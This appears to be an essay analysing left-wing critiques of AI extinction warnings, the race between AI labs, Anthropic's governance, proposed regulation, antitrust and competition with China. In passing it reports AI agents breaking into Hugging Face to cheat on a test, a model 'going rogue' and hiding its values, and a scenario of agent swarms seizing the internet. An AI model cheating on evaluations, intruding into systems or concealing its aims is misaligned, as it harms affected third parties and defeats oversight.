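Couldry uses "misalignment" for two different failures. In the technical sense, a model is misaligned when it departs from what its maker wants. The standard illustration is Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that a company tells to make paperclips, and that turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Brown (2026), in *Screaming in a windowless van*, relays the explanation that the reward reflects the maker's wishes but the maker has not specified it fully, so the system finds a way to earn it that nobody would welcome. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a small scale in July, when they broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a hacking test.

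Couldry's "deeper" misalignment is between the maker and everyone else. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* compares Bostrom's machine to profit-seeking companies and names the painkiller OxyContin in its subtitle. OxyContin relieved pain and sold extremely well, as Purdue Pharma intended. But that goal was the wrong one, because the company also earned more when doctors prescribed OxyContin too freely. In 2007, a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about how addictive the drug was.

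A perfectly obedient model can therefore still do harm. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, argues that AI will gradually corrode liberal democracy if it works exactly as intended, without any malfunction or malicious user. For example, if insurers, banks and law firms replace most of their clerks with models that never make a mistake or disobey, the wages the clerks used to earn go to the owners, who can spend part of the money on politics. Butterick expects this corrosion even if AI makes most people materially better off in the near term.

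Successful technical alignment could even worsen the problem Couldry describes. Employees sometimes refuse an order, leak a document or resign, as Coxon did, but an owner with bad aims and fully obedient machines would face no such resistance.

The aims of people who build AI can also differ from the public's for reasons unrelated to money. Garrison Lovely's *Jacobin* cover story *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) opens with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who considers superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly called efforts to protect humanity from it "speciesist". Lovely also quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton as saying that "we should not resist succession". If Page or Sutton acted on such views, most people would call their aims misaligned, but lower profits would not change either man's mind. Rowson's *AGI* (2026) makes the general point without blaming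 any economic system, arguing that safety depends on giving AI the right goals, while people have chosen the wrong goal for AI by trying to build a general intelligence at all.

Couldry's argument depends on one failure causing the other, and there is some evidence that it can. Anthropic, for example, chose to release the more usable version of Mythos 5, without the training that might have restrained it. A laboratory with no product to sell would have had less reason to choose that version.

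### Corporations as machines

People compared organisations to machines long before AI companies existed. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1950 that an organisation that uses people as cogs and levers is a machine, even if its parts are flesh and blood. In December 2017, the science-fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang applied the idea to AI. Stross described corporations as an old, slow form of artificial intelligence. Chiang argued that people in Silicon Valley imagine a machine that pursues one goal at any cost because their own companies behave that way.

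The profit motive only partly resembles AI misalignment. To make a profit, a company usually has to sell people something they want for more than it pays its workers, suppliers and lenders. Profit is a poor measure of public benefit mainly when business harms people who are neither buying nor selling. Extinction is the extreme case because it would harm everybody.

A corporation also differs from Bostrom's machine, which pursues a single goal alone, because it is made of people who disagree with one another and can be prosecuted. That difference might shrink if companies replaced most of their staff with AI agents and sold mainly to other companies that had done the same. They would then not need people as workers or customers, and pursuing profit would give them little reason to keep people fed.

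People often use the comparison to dismiss the fear of AI, saying that capitalism is the misaligned superintelligence and has been here for centuries. But if societies have struggled for so long to make corporations serve the public, it is hard to see why they would find it easier with something faster and more capable.

### Whether the race needs a profit motive

Coxon's account of the race only partly supports Couldry, because Coxon attributed Anthropic's part in it to distrust of rivals. Samuel Marks cited both that distrust and commercial reasons.

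A simple model with invented figures shows how far those two motives differ. In it, two developers each decide whether to pace their work or race.

| Choices | First developer's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 50% | 2% |
| First races, second paces | 90% | 6% |
| First paces, second races | 10% | 6% |
| Both race | 50% | 10% |

Whatever the other developer does, racing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of winning and 4 points to the chance of catastrophe. If a developer values winning at W and counts the cost of a catastrophe as L, racing looks worthwhile when

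0.40 × W > 0.04 × L, or L < 10 × W

If both developers reason this way, each still has an even chance of winning, but the risk of catastrophe rises from 2 to 10 percent.

Couldry is right that the profit motive matters, because it affects how large L is. A company that considered only its shareholders could lose no more than it was worth, so its L would be about as large as its W, and it would race. A government that valued American lives as its safety agencies do would put L at roughly 2,000 times Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation, and it would pace.

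But W can also be the value a developer places on preventing a rival's victory. On these figures, a developer that expects to earn nothing will still race if it considers that victory more than one tenth as bad as the catastrophe. By Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff reasoned in roughly this way.

OpenAI's history shows both fear of a rival and the hope of profit. The fear came first, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm because donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted. Fear may therefore be enough to start an AI race, though companies need a great deal of money to stay in it.

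Scott Alexander made a broader version of this point in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. He blamed competition itself, whether between companies or armies, because competitors who sacrifice some value for an advantage displace those who won't.

### What public ownership would change

If one public owner took over both developers in the model, neither would gain by beating the other, and racing would only add risk. Nationalising the American labs under a single authority could therefore end the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the race with China. Couldry seems to recognise this, since his definition of the disease includes competition between nations. But he describes that competition as economic, and states also compete for military power. By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them, and the Soviet Union had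 built its share without shareholders who stood to profit. The two governments did eventually sign treaties to reduce their arsenals, so rival states can agree to limits, but abolishing profit did not make those treaties possible.

The paperclip problem of a badly specified goal can also arise among human managers in a planned economy. Soviet planners set some factories' targets in tonnes, and Nikita Khrushchev complained that the factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible.

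The technical problem would remain under any owner. A publicly owned laboratory would also lack a theory of generalisation, as the companies do. It might find it easier to wait because it would have no investors to repay. But waiting helps only if researchers use the time to solve the problem.

The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* is sceptical of the usual socialist proposals to regulate the platforms, tax their windfalls, nationalise the leading firms and connect their models to a planning system. It argues that people discover what AI is for only after it is in use, and that its side effects appear in places nobody planned for. A socialist government would have to offer a better way of living with that instability, and changing who owns the firms would not provide one.

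Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, distinguish technical faults, such as a model mixing up facts, from faults in the economic system that companies exploit, such as being able to leave others to pay the environmental costs of their computing. They consider the economic faults the main influence on how AI develops. In the essay, which Schneier (2026) also posted on his blog, they recommend making companies pay those costs, taxing and redistributing their profits, enforcing antitrust law and extending directors' duties beyond the majority shareholders.

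These reforms assume that governments can change what is profitable. Commercial aviation suggests they sometimes can, since airlines seek profit but are still very safe, largely because regulators ground dangerous aircraft. Couldry's word "inevitability" is therefore too strong. Profit combined with weak regulation is a more plausible cause. Whether regulation could be strong enough for superintelligence is a separate question.

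### Anthropic's protection from shareholders

Anthropic's founders designed its corporate structure to deal with part of the problem Couldry describes. They made it a public benefit corporation, an American legal form in which directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Only shareholders can sue if directors neglect that balance.

The company's October filing gives ordinary shareholders even less power than this suggests, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their own holding company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity,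 and can do so without losing that vote. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

Investors bought the shares anyway. Radcliffe (2026), in *The SOJC AI Notebook*, reports that trading began in the week of 20 November after an $81.3 billion sale, the largest ever. A fund that bought shares has almost no say if the directors decide to delay a profitable model.

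This counts against any version of Couldry's argument in which greedy shareholders force managers to take risks, but it does not refute a version about competition. Anthropic told investors that it expects to lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, and no voting structure can remove that pressure. The company also has to sell its products to pay for the computing power for its next model, and many of its employees own shares and care about the price.

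Formal power can also fail when someone tries to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Anthropic's trustees could face a similar revolt if they tried to stop a lucrative training run.

Anthropic's structure also does little about misalignment between the maker and the public. It moves power from investors to seven founders and a few trustees, none of whom the public chose. Their aims may well be better than an investment fund's, but Coxon objected to a private company making this gamble for everyone, and Anthropic is still a private company in that sense, whoever elects its board.

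### Where Couldry and Seymour disagree

Richard Seymour called extinction talk a sales pitch in an essay published in Jacobin eight weeks before Couldry's. Both writers accept that Coxon and his colleagues are sincere, and both blame business for the damage AI is already doing.

Seymour and Couldry disagree about whether AI could do what the warning describes. Seymour calls malevolent superintelligence a "fantasy" because he denies that a model has real goals. Couldry accepts that models are getting better at hiding the values that guide them and that this threatens human survival, and he writes that OpenAI's latest model was "going rogue". So Seymour wants readers to stop being impressed by the warning, while Couldry wants them to believe it and ask why the companies haven't stopped.

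Couldry seems to have moved towards this position recently. By Bruns's account, he complained in his October 2025 keynote that public debate focused on distant and possibly unattainable visions of general AI instead of the social changes under way. That complaint is much closer to what Seymour wrote a year later.

Other writers on the left divide along similar lines. Blix and Glimmer argue in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* that dismissing AI doomerism as advertising "falls woefully short" when people are losing their jobs and visas because of AI. Their argument is about present politics and doesn't commit them to Couldry's view of extinction. Akrawi (2026) accepts in *The silent bomb* that people could lose control of AI systems but calls this "just the tip of the iceberg". Akrawi thinks the graver danger is that the owners of AI will use it to shape what billions of people think.

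Further research could settle part of the disagreement between Couldry and Seymour. If models' misleading reasoning turned out to be a clumsy by-product of training, with no stable aim behind it, Couldry would lose his most dramatic example. His criticisms of the data grab and of dependence on chatbots would still apply to an obedient product. Seymour's technical argument would fail if a model were found to have pursued a hidden aim for months, but he could still be right that fear helps companies raise money.

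## Objections to what Coxon and the companies propose

Some critics focus more on what people should do about the danger than on what causes it. Within two days of Coxon's resignation, a friend who reports on the arts asked Emily Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, what anyone was supposed to do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that his posts gave her no answer. He had named no project that a company could shut down, no law that Congress could pass and no executive who should step down, and had published no emails or screenshots of managers ignoring a warning sign. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" and expected the resulting fear to produce "terrible policy".

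### What Coxon asked for

Forlini's complaint about remedies was slightly unfair even then, because Coxon's posts had mentioned pacing agreements and a possible temporary ban. But he suggested nothing the arts reporter could do, and he left out most of what would turn a ban into a policy, such as who would impose it, what would count as an improvement, how an inspector would detect a breach and when the ban would end.

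On 5 October Coxon testified in person to the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. He said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" on the current path, and that this could end in extinction (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). This went further than his posts, although he gave better-than-even odds only for losing control, not for extinction. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

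ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) calls him a leading voice for regulation. He told the council that AI could bring tremendous benefits, but that events were more likely to get out of control without transparency and safeguards. The council's proposals would require companies to disclose information about their AI tools, require a third party to approve AI systems in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of any fines.

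Forlini's objection about remedies is therefore much weaker than it was in September, though Coxon's own requests remain general. Her objection about evidence mostly still holds, because Coxon produced no documents to support his claim about unread code, although an auditor could check it. Others have given more specific evidence, so regulators no longer need it from Coxon. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said he had sent its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon, and that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach contains far more detail than any single employee could have supplied.

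Forlini thought Coxon's lack of detail might help, because colleagues could follow him without proving a case. Paying whistleblowers part of the fines would encourage the better-documented disclosures she wanted.

### Why companies that fear AI keep building it

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes a harsher objection to the companies in its title. The objection applies even if the danger isn't real, as long as the companies believe it is. Years earlier, after Microsoft's Kevin Scott and others signed a statement on extinction risk, PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* asked the signatories why they did not "just stop".

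OpenAI came close to accepting the principle at the New York hearing. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk, and none could. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She added that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that they can keep it under human control. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, nobody can yet make that case for it.

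The companies answer that less careful developers would take their place. Set out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. If a careful company stops, others will build equally dangerous systems about as soon.
2. Those others would take fewer precautions, or would use the systems for worse ends.
3. A careful company that keeps building can make the others safer.
4. It removes more danger this way than it adds by speeding up the field.

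In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how one company is supposed to improve the rest through a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can copy, and it asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says that after a few such conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

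The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar argument in 1973. He imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but needs work and hears of a job researching them. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take it. Williams thought that a moral theory on which George should obviously accept left out his integrity. Coxon in effect refused. The case for accepting is easier to make for George than for Anthropic, because George would slow the research by being less enthusiastic, while Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace of AI development.

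### Whether the argument justifies leading

It is now less clear that other developers would all carry on regardless. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, notes that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind all publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down on the day he made it. If the leading American labs would all rather go slower, none of them can easily justify going fast by pointing to the others' enthusiasm. They can still say that they don't trust one another's promises, or that China would not join in.

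AI developers also commonly believe that their rivals are less responsible, which gives some reason to doubt the belief. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year, but sees no point in slowing down, because other companies' models would end his career anyway. He wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. He and Amodei can't both be right about whose lead would be worse, but each man's belief gives him a reason to keep working.

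There is some evidence for the Race to the Top. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI said the same day it would match the commitment. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four organisations. But a leader can also set a bad example. MacInnes reports in *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’* that Anthropic had refused to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing. A rival could cite that refusal to justify doing the same.

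Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy overall, but says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. A company could therefore stay somewhat behind instead of quitting or leading. The invented figures below show why this option matters, assuming a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if the company quits.

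| What the company does | Extra risk from speeding up the field | Reduction from its influence on others | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quits | None | None | 10% |
| Stays somewhat behind | None | 15% | 8.5% |
| Leads | 25% | 30% | 8.75% (10% × 1.25 × 0.7) |

On these figures, leading is safer than quitting, so the companies' answer to Current Affairs holds. But staying behind is safer than leading, even with half the influence. The figures are guesses, though, and different ones would reverse the order. Nobody has measured either effect. The argument that others would build the technology anyway compares leading only with quitting, so it can't justify leading by itself.

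The need to understand dangerous systems is also not a conclusive reason to build them. Amodei writes that today's models are a gold mine for safety research, whereas studying 2023 models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a good reason for researchers to have access to capable models. METR and the UK institute get access without building any, although they depend on companies to grant it. A company that stayed a few months behind the leaders would have very capable models of its own to study, but it might earn less to fund the research.

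The companies' argument would be weaker if it turned out that rivals had released models earlier because Anthropic had released one, or had copied its safety practices only when doing so required little sacrifice. It would also be much weaker if competitors accepted limits that outsiders could verify and Anthropic still pressed ahead.

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would persuade the company, which has a large financial interest in never reaching that conclusion. The promise would be more credible if Anthropic published a threshold and let an outsider judge whether the evidence met it.

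### The remedies on offer

Amodei's September plan has three steps: each company admits outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those countries' governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. His November essay also proposes legislation, including a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

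Gary Marcus's *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), published the day after Coxon resigned, calls for a halt to building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust to follow instructions. Marcus says his p(doom) is low but his "p(dystopia)" is high, and he would lift the ban once the labs had fixed their problems. He would prefer government action but does not expect any, so he proposes a public boycott as a last resort.

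The table compares these proposals with Coxon's ban, Jensen Huang's preference for relying on existing law, and three federal proposals that Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

| Proposal | Who acts | What it limits | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's temporary ban | Not specified | Improvements in model capabilities | Not specified |
| Amodei's September plan | Companies, then governments | The pace of improvement | Outside evaluators inside each company |
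| Marcus's boycott | Customers | Demand for untrustworthy AI | Customers judge for themselves |
| Existing law | Courts and agencies | Conduct that is already illegal | Investigations and lawsuits, usually afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations |
| MONITOR Act | The same | Release of advanced models without approval | Evaluations before release |
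| SAFE AI Act | The same | Dangerous models and, if the government chooses, the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators inside companies |

The boycott at least gives Forlini's friend something to do. Newport supported it and said it targeted Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. That would limit its effect, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and losing a free chatbot user saves the company some computing costs. Marcus wants developers to return to deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. But a language model can be made almost deterministic by always choosing the most likely next word, and it will then repeat its mistakes instead of varying them.

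By October, Marcus had proposed a narrower remedy. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), he compares such agents to cars with defective brakes. A recall would deal with the products that worry him most and leave the rest on sale, but it would not cover agents that a company is still testing, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the same gap, because its approval requirement applies at release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closer to closing it because it would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

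Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious of the three proposals, would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Amodei warned in his September essay that within six to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is even roughly right, these measures would start too late for the first danger he describes.

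Trump could also veto the bills. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. But overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house. In late September, Trump signed an agreement with the companies that relies on voluntary steps.

### Antitrust law

A private agreement to slow down could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause looks very much like one.

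Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. A society of engineers once told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The court called this argument an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. If each lab decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk, but each can also resume whenever it likes. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Felstead thinks the labs could more easily defend an arrangement in which each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses. Notifying rivals, verifying compliance and punishing labs that break the pause would make it work, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an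 agreement.

Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint uses the executives' words. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers say the companies therefore knew the legal risk and went ahead. They call the deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and want triple damages and an injunction. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

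The subscribers still have to prove that there was an agreement, and executives can support the same idea without making one. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something, which may be hard because even the Astra model that OpenAI withheld had a successor by mid-November. The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because a company's lawyers may prefer to avoid years of litigation.

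Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without one. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. An earlier article in Lawfare suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such guidance would help with joint testing more than with a pause, which would restrict output and perhaps suppress innovation. The Mercatus Center told the two agencies to ask whether cooperation harms consumers, and listed both effects among the harms. An American waiver would also leave the companies exposed in Europe, where Constantin says there is no equivalent body to ask for one.

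A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that stop training to comply with a statute are not conspiring with one another. The antitrust objection is therefore much stronger against the industry coordination in Amodei's second step than against Coxon's ban, provided that Congress imposes the ban.

### Regulatory capture

One objection is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race when he proposed it. For example, the plan would have governments require rivals to adopt testing practices Anthropic already follows. *Anthropic Armageddon*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, says that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

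One sentence in Amodei's September essay supports this suspicion. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. Under a cap on model capability, the others could catch up once the leader reached it.

Karpf's best argument is against the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He expects evaluators either to earn far less than the engineers beside them and eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, or to depend on the same funders as the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

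Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators only partly address this objection. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company says that six METR staff have employee-like access and that it cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The evaluators can therefore embarrass Anthropic, but they can't order it to stop a training run. Turner made a related criticism in New York, objecting to Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded oversight body.

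Other critics say that the companies want too little regulation, not too much. MacInnes points out that only weeks before Altman and Musk endorsed a slowdown, they attended a meeting of technology ministers where the American government promoted a hands-off approach. Both accusations could be true if a company mainly wants to write the rules itself. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes how OpenAI published a complete blueprint for federal regulation in June, while Congress was still looking for an approach.

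Capture is a reason to keep companies from drafting and enforcing their own rules, but not to give up on rules altogether. Karpf himself wants stronger government enforcement. Public evaluators with legal powers, as in the SAFE AI Act, would answer much of his objection, although a government agency can also become too friendly with the firms it inspects.

### Competition with China

The commentator Alyssa Farah Griffin wrote, the day after Coxon resigned, that it was "meaningless for the US to self-regulate when China continues advancing". This is too strong, because American rules could still prevent accidents at American labs. But a slowdown might gain little time if China didn't join it. As a rough calculation, if Chinese labs are three months behind and American labs halve their speed, the lead would disappear in six months. The slowdown would have gained only three months by then, and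 Amodei wants a year or two.

Amodei answers this objection by proposing to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement on safety. If the restrictions halved China's speed as well, the American lead would last. They might also make China less willing to agree to anything, although in September the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Marcus answers the same objection by saying, "It is time to make a deal with China."

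A deal would need a way to detect cheating. Felstead quotes Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause, which include labs in several countries stopping under the same terms and each verifying that the others have stopped. Inspectors could probably find the largest data centres because they use so much electricity. They would find it much harder to tell what a data centre was computing, or whether researchers had discovered a way to get the same ability from fewer chips.

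Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead rather than demonstrating it. A slightly better model doesn't obviously give a country military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. Bauschard also doubts that the United States could control an AI powerful enough to make those irrelevant. If it couldn't, a Chinese government that understood the danger would have its own reason to accept a limit.
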